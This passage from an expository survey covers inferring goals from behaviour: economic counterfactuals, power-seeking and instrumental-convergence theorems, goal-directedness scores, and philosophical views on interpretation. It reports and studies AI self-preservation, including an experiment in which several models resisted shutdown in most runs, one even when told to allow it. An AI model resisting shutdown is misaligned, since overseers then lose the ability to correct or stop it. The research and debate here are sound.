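The same reasoning works for repeated choices. Let πₐ be the list of payoffs from action a in each state, Fₐ the matrix of transition probabilities under a, and β the discount factor. The present value of choosing a forever is (I − βFₐ)⁻¹πₐ, where I is the identity matrix. For any two actions a and j, the choice probabilities determine the difference

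(I − βFₐ)⁻¹πₐ − (I − βFⱼ)⁻¹πⱼ.

Potential shaping cancels out of this difference. If choices under a new policy depend on payoffs only through such differences, every rationalization predicts the same choices.

For policies that replace πₐ with Hₐπₐ + gₐ, where Hₐ is a known matrix and gₐ a known list of amounts, Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an exact condition. Write Aₐ for (I − βFₐ)(I − βFⱼ)⁻¹, and Ãₐ for the same matrix under the new transition probabilities. The data identify the new choices exactly when

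HₐAₐ = ÃₐHⱼ

for every action a other than the reference action j. A grant leaves both H matrices equal to the identity and does not change the transitions, so the condition holds whatever the size of the grant. The condition contains no payoffs, so a researcher can check it before estimating any.

Only a few changes to payoffs lead to the same predictions under every rationalization, whatever the transition probabilities. These are adding amounts specified in advance, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and adding the same quantity to all payoffs. Predictions also stay the same across rationalizations when an option is removed, if the remaining options work as before. When an option is added, behavior is predictable only if the new option's payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing options. Giving one group the payoffs of another, as studies of wage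 gaps sometimes do, usually makes predictions depend on the rationalization.

Rationalizations of the same policy usually predict different behavior when the transition probabilities change, as with the rewards that Skalse and colleagues transfer to a new environment. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, showed this for economic models in 2014. Many economists still study such changes, such as how firms would respond to more volatile demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most of these predictions are sound if the researcher has correctly assumed how payoffs depend on market conditions. For example, a firm's payoff might be an unknown fixed cost plus an observable measure of profit multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Sufficient variation in the market identifies the coefficient but not the fixed cost, and the response to more volatile demand depends only on the part that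 the data identify.

In other cases, simplifying assumptions can make predictions wrong. To estimate a model of market entry, researchers often set either the fixed cost of operating or the scrap value of a closed firm to zero. In a simulation with the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated profits were too high, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values also had to be high to match the observed choices. The model then overpredicted how often firms would enter and leave under a percentage subsidy. Setting the scrap value to zero instead made the estimated entry costs low or even negative, and could reverse the predicted direction of the subsidy's effect.

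Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar result in real data on American farmland. They compared a model that set some costs of switching between land uses to zero with one that estimated these costs from land prices. Both models fit the farmers' choices and predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertilizer.

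The agent's gain or loss from a policy is harder to identify than its choices. Rationalizations that predict the same choices may disagree on how much better off the agent will be, though they agree on both when the policy is a grant of a fixed amount. Even when they disagree on the choices, the data may still limit an outcome to a range of values. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest possible limits in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, and show that the values consistent with the data form an interval when the outcome is a single number, such as an average gain in welfare.

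### What most goals would lead an agent to do

When rationalizations disagree about a new situation, most of them may still make the same prediction. The best-known claims of this kind concern whether AI systems would resist shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the first formal versions by counting reward functions.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a place where it must stay forever, or right to a room where it can choose one of two places and stay there. It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. Any three different reward values can be assigned to the three places in six ways. The highest value is on the right in four of them and on the left in two, so going right is best for twice as many reward functions.

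The proof of the general result relies on swapping rewards. If going left is best under some reward function, exchanging the left reward with one of those on the right gives a reward function under which going right is best. No two reward functions that favor left become the same one after the swap, so whatever the starting reward values, at least as many rearrangements of them favor right as favor left. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and say that most reward functions favor an action if, in every orbit, at least as many favor it as favor the alternative.

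"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it can achieve from there, averaged over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power is 1/2 in a state the agent can't leave and 2/3 where it can choose which of two states to stay in. Shutdown resembles the first case because the agent can't leave it. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

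The same theorem implies that an agent will usually not settle in any particular spot in a room, so the theorem gives no special role to survival. Shutdown is different because it is irreversible, whereas an agent can pass through a spot on its way elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues counted all reward functions, including many that training rules out. Krakovna and Kramar count only those that fit the agent's behavior in training, which they call training-compatible goals. Their proof also swaps rewards. Suppose shutting down is optimal in a new state, but the agent could instead reach another new state and keep returning to it. Let V be the expected number of visits to that other state, with later visits discounted. Shutdown brings its reward only once, so if V is above 1 and no reward is negative, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than the other state's. If we swap the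 two rewards, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown and visiting the other state repeatedly.

Whether V is above 1 depends on the discount factor γ, which is higher for a more patient agent. If the agent first reaches the state after ten steps and can then stay, V = γ⁹/(1 − γ). This is 3.9 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.004 for γ = 0.5. If n states meet the condition, each reward function that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90 percent of the reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

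The swap must not change which behavior was optimal in training. Krakovna and Kramar point out that the agent never visited the states involved, so its training rewards stay the same. This is enough only if the agent could not have reached those states during training. If it could have, a large reward there would have made its actual behavior suboptimal. In the CoinRun example, the agent could not reach levels with the coin in a new position during training, so the problem does not arise.

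### From counting goals to predicting behavior

Even if most goals favor an action, the probability that the agent takes it depends on how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to specify good reward functions. To see how much the weights matter, suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down or settle in one of several places, and cares only about the reward where it ends up. The table gives the probability that shutting down is best under four assumptions, all of which could be consistent with the same behavior in training.

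| Assumption about the rewards | One place | Nine places |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and all places get independent rewards from the same distribution | 50% | 10% |
| Shutdown is worth 0, and each place is independently as likely to be good as bad | 50% | 0.2% |
| Shutdown is worth 0, and the places are either all good or all bad, with equal chances | 50% | 50% |
| As in the first row, except that training makes each reward function that favors shutdown 100 times as likely | 99% | 92% |

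The first row corresponds to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. Their result would also hold for many other distributions, as long as swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state never changes a goal's probability. The third row describes an agent that either likes or dislikes being active in general, so having more places to go does not make shutdown less attractive. In the last row, most reward functions still favor avoiding shutdown, but the agent will probably shut down.

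In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Nick Bostrom made well known. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and the preservation of their goals. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. How much the agent desires one possible course of events is independent of how much it desires any other. The average is the same for every course of events, and each desire is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it.

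Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in a one-off decision, whatever the acts are, because every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image in which everything above the average is as far below it. An agent that prefers surviving to shutting down under one set of desires prefers shutting down under its mirror image. With n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. The second row of the table shows how low this probability can be. Its nine places and shutdown make ten acts, and 1/2⁹ is about 0.2 percent.

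Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. As an example of the third bias, suppose the agent is offered ten different prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, it will turn down the first with probability 90 percent. This third bias agrees with Turner and colleagues, whose agent goes right because it has more options there.

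The objection is that having more choices is different from surviving. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of its available plans begin with playing. Similarly, destroying humanity might leave an AI with fewer choices, since people's actions create many of the decisions an agent has to make.

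Gallow also objects that much of the formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, leaves out things an agent might care about. Their reward functions depend only on the state, so they cannot represent an agent's preferences about what it does to get there. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, may not want to stop calculating to acquire more computers, even if they would help. Something can be useful for most goals without being worth the effort of getting it; for example, most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires.

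Those who proved the theorems seem not to have published a reply to Gallow, but part of one follows from their assumptions. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, shutdown is the option that ends all further choices, so Gallow's third bias supports their conclusion there. The dispute is therefore more about how often real decisions have this form than about the mathematics. Other critics reject even some of what Gallow concedes. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

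Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Thorstad's objection to Krakovna and Kramar rests on a similar point. In the example, someone comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If all goals that fit past behavior were equally likely, the person would have at most an even chance of walking away, and less if they could harm the snake or use it to scare children. But someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. If AI systems generalize in the same way, they are closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

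The evidence on how well such learning carries over is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. Counting the goals compatible with training could not have predicted such differences, because the count leaves out how a model interprets its instructions.

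## Scores of goal-directedness that search over rationalizations

An observer who cannot tell which goal an agent has can still measure how well the best candidate goal predicts the agent's behavior. Suppose the observer lists ten goals that someone with an umbrella might have. If "wants to stay dry" predicts 90 percent of what the person does and no other goal on the list predicts more, then the best score for that behavior and that list is 90 percent, whichever goal the person actually has.

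Let s(π, U) measure how well the goal U explains the policy π. The observer can take the highest value that any goal achieves, or an average weighted by w:

S(π) = max_U s(π, U) or S(π) = Σ_U w(U) s(π, U).

In both cases U drops out, so S depends only on the policy, the list of goals, the measure s and any weights. S is therefore the same for all rationalizations of the policy. The hard part is choosing s so that S distinguishes between policies, since every policy perfectly fits the goal of doing what that policy prescribes.

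### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's solution is to require that the explanation be much simpler than the behavior. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

C measures complexity in bits, so the left side is the number of bits needed to do as well as the agent. C(U) is the number of bits needed to state the goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, plays the same role for the prior ζ, measuring how far it departs from a standard prior ζ₀ that favors simple environments. The score is the largest g that any choice of ζ and U allows.

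Suppose one delivery robot always takes the fastest route through a city and another follows a long random list of turns. The complexities in the table are invented.

| Robot and explanation | Prior | Utility | Simplest policy that does as well | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast robot wants to arrive quickly | 40 | 60 | 900 | 800 |
| Fast robot wants to do exactly what it does | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
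| Fast robot wants nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random robot wants to arrive quickly | 40 | 60 | 30 | −70 |
| Random robot wants to do exactly what it does | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

If no other explanation does better, the fast robot scores 800 and the random one 0. A utility function that copies the policy is as complex as the policy, so it doesn't raise the score. A utility function that is always zero is simple, but standing still does just as well under it. Flashing its lights in an elaborate pattern wouldn't raise the fast robot's score either, because a 900-bit policy without the flashing would arrive just as quickly. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar score, the complexity of an agent's behavior minus that of the simplest utility function corresponding to it.

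C must measure more than program length, because the shortest program for a policy is at most a few bits longer than any explanation of it. By length alone, the fast robot would have a C of little more than 100 bits. Kosoy therefore also counts the time and memory needed to produce the policy and to run it. Time counts logarithmically, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as storing n bits. A policy can then have a much higher C than its goal, because finding a good plan is often much harder than recognizing one. Another version keeps C as program length but takes ζ₀ to be the Solomonoff prior, a universal prior that no program can compute exactly. In this version, g is infinite if no computable policy does as well as π.

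Kosoy intended the divergence to exclude dogmatic priors, but as written it barely penalizes them. D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is large when ζ gives very little weight to environments that have substantial weight in ζ₀, not when ζ adds a contrived one. With ε = 0.1, a dogmatic prior built from ζ₀ gives ζ₀ one eleventh of the weight, so the divergence is at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Suppose the random robot has such a prior and a simple 60-bit goal, and only a copy of its list does as well. Its score is then about 836, higher than the fast robot's.

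The formula in Kosoy's 2023 research agenda avoids this problem:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

M is a programming language that defines the agent's prior, K is program length in a fixed reference language, and the minimum is over all policies that do at least as well as π. A language with a dogmatic prior has to contain the policy, so K(U, M) is about as large as K(π′) and the score is about zero.

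Changing the reference language changes Kosoy's score by at most a constant. If that constant is 200 bits, a robot that scores 800 still outranks one that scores 0, but robots that score 800 and 700 could swap ranks. An older measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's expected reward over computable environments, has no such guarantee, and Leike and Hutter call it entirely subjective.

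One commenter objected that some very capable planners have short programs. A brute-force search for the best plan can be written in few bits, even if it takes extremely long to run, so the 2023 formula may give it a low score. Kosoy agrees and regards that formula as a toy model, to be replaced by one that penalizes computation.

### Can the score recover the goal?

The utility function that achieves the highest score is a natural guess at what the agent wants. Kosoy hopes that this guess is nearly unique for agents with high scores, though nobody expects it to be unique for an object like a rock. This hope runs contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior alone cannot reveal preferences.

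The 2023 agenda stated a conjecture for the extreme case of AIXI, with a known prior. If the same policy is AIXI's for two computable utility functions U₁ and U₂, the conjecture holds that they are locally equivalent. This means that for every infinite history there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

U₁ = αU₂ + β

for all histories that share a long enough beginning with it.

In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R questioned the conjecture using the example of an AI that plays Go. If some weird position were worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy would presumably stay the same. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was obviously false as stated. Let U₂ equal U₁ except after some action that the agent never takes, where U₂ is 0. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this change can't make the unused action more attractive, and the policy remains optimal. But if U₁ values some histories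 after that action more than others, no positive α relates the two utilities, because U₂ assigns 0 to all of those histories. Skalse and colleagues found the same freedom in rewards for suboptimal actions.

Kosoy suggested several repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, not on actions.
- Let rewards depend only on how the environment would respond to the agent from then on.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce.
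- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

The third may be too weak for Kosoy's purpose, which is to build an AI that pursues a person's goals better than the person does. Such an AI would have to evaluate actions the person never took. Kosoy does not know how to extend the fourth to agents with finite scores.

Another commenter found a counterexample to the first repair. Let k be the number of times an agent sees a green light before it first sees a red one, and let

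U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ,

with both equal to 1 if the light is always green. If one button makes green more likely, always pressing it is optimal for both. Near the history in which the light is always green, local equivalence requires α + β = 1, and therefore α = (3/2)ᵏ for every large k. No single number satisfies this.

A policy of always pressing one button is so simple that its score is close to zero, so the example doesn't settle what happens when the score is infinite. The commenter suspected that the problem persists at infinite scores but had no example. Kosoy has since marked the original conjecture as false and noted that other versions might be true. Even a corrected version would assume that the observer knows the agent's prior.

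### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. They define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does.

To turn a goal into predictions, they consider every level of success an agent could have and take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision among n actions, these are the Boltzmann policies π_β, so

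MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

For several decisions, the terms are added up, and the predictions come from entropy-maximizing policies.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks toward it 80 percent of the time. The best Boltzmann policy also predicts 80 percent. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing uniformly, so MEG is 0.19. MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, if the mouse always went to the cheese, and 0 if it chose at random.

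A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the maximum includes negative values of β, which describe an agent that minimizes the utility. This is the familiar reversal of signs. MacDermott and colleagues accept it because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a result was an accident, and avoiding the cheese every time by chance is as unlikely as finding it every time. They mention that the score could be made negative for agents that do worse than chance. This would separate the two mice, but only by assuming that an agent wants what it gets more often than chance.

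If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the maximum score over a class of utility functions. The class matters because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. Kosoy penalizes such goals, whereas MacDermott and colleagues let the observer exclude them by choosing which variables the utility may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would tell us little.

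For a known utility, their algorithm adjusts β step by step. The slope of the predictive score is

E_π[U] − E_πβ[U],

so the algorithm raises β while the observed agent earns more than the model predicts, and lowers it while the agent earns less. At β = 0 the model acts at random, so MEG is above zero whenever the agent's expected utility differs from that of random behavior. For an unknown utility, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents the utility function. This search may stop short of the best one, so it yields only a lower bound. Both algorithms need to try out policies in the environment.

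MacDermott and colleagues tested these scores in a 4-by-10 grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward the cliff. As they raised the share of random moves from 10 to 90 percent, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the highest score the search found fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many policies reach a large goal. The best score the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. The search gave a stable score but favored a goal the agent did not have. With the one-square goal, the search reached only 34.3, below the true reward's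 37.8, presumably because it did not find the best utility function.

### Agents and devices

Random behavior is a weak rival for a goal. A robot that turns whenever it meets a wall may spend more time beside walls than a random walker does. It then has a positive MEG for "be near walls", although a simple reflex explains it completely. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with reflexes directly. They average the probability of the observed actions over a set of devices, which map inputs to outputs, and over a set of agents, which pursue goals with some errors. Calling these averages M_d and M_g, and giving both kinds of system equal weight at first, Bayes' rule yields

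P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four colored balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Movement | Devices | Agents | More probable |
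|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Changes its target on the way, if agents have one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Changes its target on the way, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

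The straight path favors an agent by about 940 to 1, while the random moves give an 8 percent probability of an agent. The last two rows describe the same movement, but the verdict reverses because the observer allows agents to change goals.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal set of devices, which contains every computable device. Some of these devices are planners, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the length of a planning program more than describing it as an agent. They suggest limiting this by penalizing devices for computing time. But agents' planning would then go unpenalized and everything may look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective.

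### How much still depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their examples concern MEG.

In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse. MEG is therefore 0 for every mouse, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes all behavior equally goal-directed. The objection is weak if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because a mouse's movements in that grid provide no evidence about cheese.

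They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, its MEG is 0, the lowest possible score. If utility may depend on the side from which it falls, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, the highest possible. The score therefore depends on which variables the observer chooses.

Their best argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If these goals always coincide in the observed situations, they get the same score. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues adds to the problem: if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An agent that plans for next week by influencing tomorrow, for example, must score at least as high for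 tomorrow, so we cannot identify its final goal by choosing the one with the highest score.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard point out that MEG's causal diagrams do not allow loops, which arise when two mice compete for the same cheese and each responds to the other. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially. Kosoy's definition allows a second mouse as part of the environment, but the score would be no easier to compute.

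The three scores leave different choices to the observer:

| | Kosoy's score | MEG with unknown utility | Agents and devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | Searches for the best | Searches for the best | Averages over a list |
| What goals may concern | Any computable feature of a history | Observer chooses the variables | Observer chooses the list |
| The agent's beliefs | Searches over priors | Observer supplies the environment | Observer supplies the environment or a prior |
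| How the agent errs | No error model | Fixed form, with the amount fitted | Fixed form, averaged over amounts |
| What counts as simple | Reference language and prices for computation | No penalty | Weights on goals and devices |

Of the three scores, Kosoy's removes the most choices, but nobody has a practical way to compute it. All three still require choosing where the agent ends and its environment begins, since each starts from a given set of inputs and outputs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this boundary is arbitrary for nearly all agents, and that any attribution of agency depends on such choices.

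Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the scores describe a relation between a policy and a framework. But observers who agree on the framework must all get the same score for the same policy, whatever they think the agent wants. Whether that score is useful depends on how much it changes under other reasonable frameworks. The random robot still ranks low after a change of language that moves scores by 200 bits, but adding one assumption about agents changes the verdict on the triangle that changed its target.

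Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, respond to such problems by examining the agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The model may have a slight preference for keys, or it may wrongly expect them to be useful.

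Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. An observer with such a map can check whether a wrong move would have been right if the map were accurate, which helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of interest in the goal. The policy alone does not contain this information, because two systems could make the same moves with different internal maps.

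## Whether there are facts about goals and beliefs that behavior leaves open

Classifiers like the ones Arghal and colleagues trained can reveal internal differences between two systems with the same policy. Whether these differences could settle what the systems want depends on what makes it true that an agent has a goal or a belief. On one view, goals and beliefs are ways of describing behavior, so there are no facts about them beyond what all the best-fitting rationalizations share. On another view, one rationalization is true and the rest are false, even if no behavior could show which. The theorems are compatible with both views because they establish only which rationalizations fit the behavior.

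### Quine's translators

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine defended the first view for the meanings of words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl. But a second translator, who thinks the word means "undetached rabbit part", would expect the same answers, because every rabbit has parts attached to it, such as an ear.

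Quine thought that nothing makes one translation right and the other wrong, so the translators' problem was not just a lack of evidence. He reasoned that a question has an answer only if the physical facts settle it, as the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules settles its temperature. For meaning, he took the relevant physical facts to be the speaker's dispositions to say yes or no, and these fit both translations.

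The same argument would imply that if rationalizations of a complete policy disagree about a goal, there is no fact about that goal. The argument assumes that only behavior can make a translation correct. Someone who thinks that events inside the speaker's head can also do so may agree that physical facts settle everything and still reject Quine's conclusion.

### Davidson's temperature scales

Quine's student Donald Davidson accepted that several interpretations can fit the same behavior but denied that this makes meaning unreal. Suppose one interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome, and another takes it to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome. If the second also takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, both interpreters count "Rome is a city in Italy" as true. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, since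 temperature is real even though it can be measured on either scale.

The comparison with temperature scales works well for the zero and unit of utility. Converting utilities by U₂ = aU₁ + b, with a > 0, changes no preference, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by F = 1.8C + 32 changes no temperature. It therefore makes no sense to ask which set of utilities is the real one.

Other rationalizations differ more than two temperature scales do. Davidson himself discussed a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations, but what she says is true under the first and false under the second.

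Rationalizations can also disagree about what an agent would do in a new environment. The two reward functions that explained the same moves on a slippery grid would lead an agent to move in opposite directions on a grid that isn't slippery. A defender of Davidson could reply that a complete policy also covers histories in which the agent discovers that the ground is no longer slippery. All rationalizations of a complete policy agree on what the agent will do, so rationalizations disagree about new cases only when the observer has seen only part of the policy.

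But this reply doesn't help an engineer who wants to build a machine to pursue a person's goals. If the planner is unknown, a reward function R and its negative −R can both fit the person's complete policy, but machines that maximize them may do opposite things. Switching a thermostat's display from Celsius to Fahrenheit, by contrast, doesn't change whether it heats or cools the room. A defender of the first view must therefore say either that neither machine serves the person better, or that something other than behavior determines which one does.

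### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett holds that beliefs can be real, but he ties them closely to prediction. Taking the intentional stance toward a system means predicting its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this approach for language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. On their reading of Dennett, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does.

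They accept that this may leave the content of a belief partly open. Suppose someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. We could say this person believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Many such attributions predict the same behavior, and there may be no deeper fact about which is correct.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the stance. An observer interprets a system as acting as if it were in a certain environment and trying to bring about a certain event, called success, at least once. The paper proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, so having some goal in this sense does not distinguish people from thermostats. There is an interpretation under which the observed policy is the only optimal one if and only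 if that policy is deterministic.

Even the way a system revises its beliefs can depend on the interpretation. Suppose a robot throws two darts in the dark, the first to the left and the second to the right, and never learns whether either hits. One explanation is that the robot believes the target is 60 percent likely to be on the left and wants to hit it at least once. If the robot always hits when it aims at the correct side, one throw to each side guarantees success.

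If the robot still gave the left a 60 percent probability and wanted its second throw to succeed, it would aim left again. Its throw to the right makes sense if it is now sure the target is on the right, as it would be if it had learned that the first dart missed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs in this way, as if the system had learned that it had not yet succeeded. They also show how to construct another interpretation, with the same chance of success for every policy, in which the system learns only from what it observes.

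### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed more than behavior to count. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the workings of his body, his history, and what causes what. Lewis asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He assumed that two Karls who were physically identical could not differ in their beliefs, but this leaves room for two people who behave identically to differ. He proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation:

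| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to by our standards, with allowances for his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true in his language and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
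| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis wanted to spell out the rationalization principle as expected utility maximization, so on its own it leaves all the ambiguity of the umbrella inequality. The principle of charity can remove some of this ambiguity. Lewis's more careful version of it requires that some common way of learning from evidence lead approximately to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's beliefs given his, and that some common set of basic values underlie both our desires and his.

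As described earlier, Smith and Jones place the same bets on whether their wives will survive an operation, although Smith gives survival a probability of 0.5 and Jones 0.8. If an observer learns that one of the husbands has read the records of 100 similar operations, 80 of which succeeded, the principle of charity is a reason to attribute the belief of 0.8 to him. The observer then uses a fact about the husband's past, not about his policy, to choose between two explanations that fit his bets equally well.

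The training data of an AI system could play a similar role, but charity also assumes shared basic values. Lewis presented his principles as a summary of common sense about people. He regarded the claim that people fit them as empirical, and a system trained by humans might not fit them. The principles thus resemble the normative assumptions of Armstrong and Mindermann, except that Lewis thought his principles help define what "belief" and "desire" mean.

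Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain. If no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, there may be several equally good compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that some constraints had not yet been found. He called this a credo, which is not a reason to expect that the missing constraints exist.

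According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later added the rule that a correct interpretation favors natural properties. Under this rule, "green" means green rather than "green until some date and blue afterwards", even if the speaker's usage so far fits both. The same rule would favor "wants to stay dry" over "wants to stay dry until 2040 and get wet afterwards".

### Three machines with one policy

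A stricter realist view identifies beliefs and goals with internal states that cause behavior. In the version Smith and colleagues call representational, a system believes something only if it has an internal structure that reflects that belief, such as a sentence in an inner language. They prefer Dennett's view, in which such a structure is perhaps enough for belief but not necessary.

Three hypothetical machines illustrate what looking inside can add. All of them bet on the operation as Smith and Jones do. Machine A stores Smith's probabilities and utilities and multiplies them. Machine B does the same with Jones's. Machine C stores only the products. When a scan result arrives, A and B update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. C multiplies each of its two products by the probability of that result given the corresponding outcome (0.6 and 0.2 for a good scan, as before).

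| | Stored at first (lives, dies) | After a good scan | Value of a bet on survival relative to one on death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, worths 10 and 10 | Probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 | 3 |
| Machine B | Probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, worths 6.25 and 25 | Probabilities 0.92 and 0.08 | 3 |
| Machine C | Products 5 and 5 | Products 3 and 1 | 3 |

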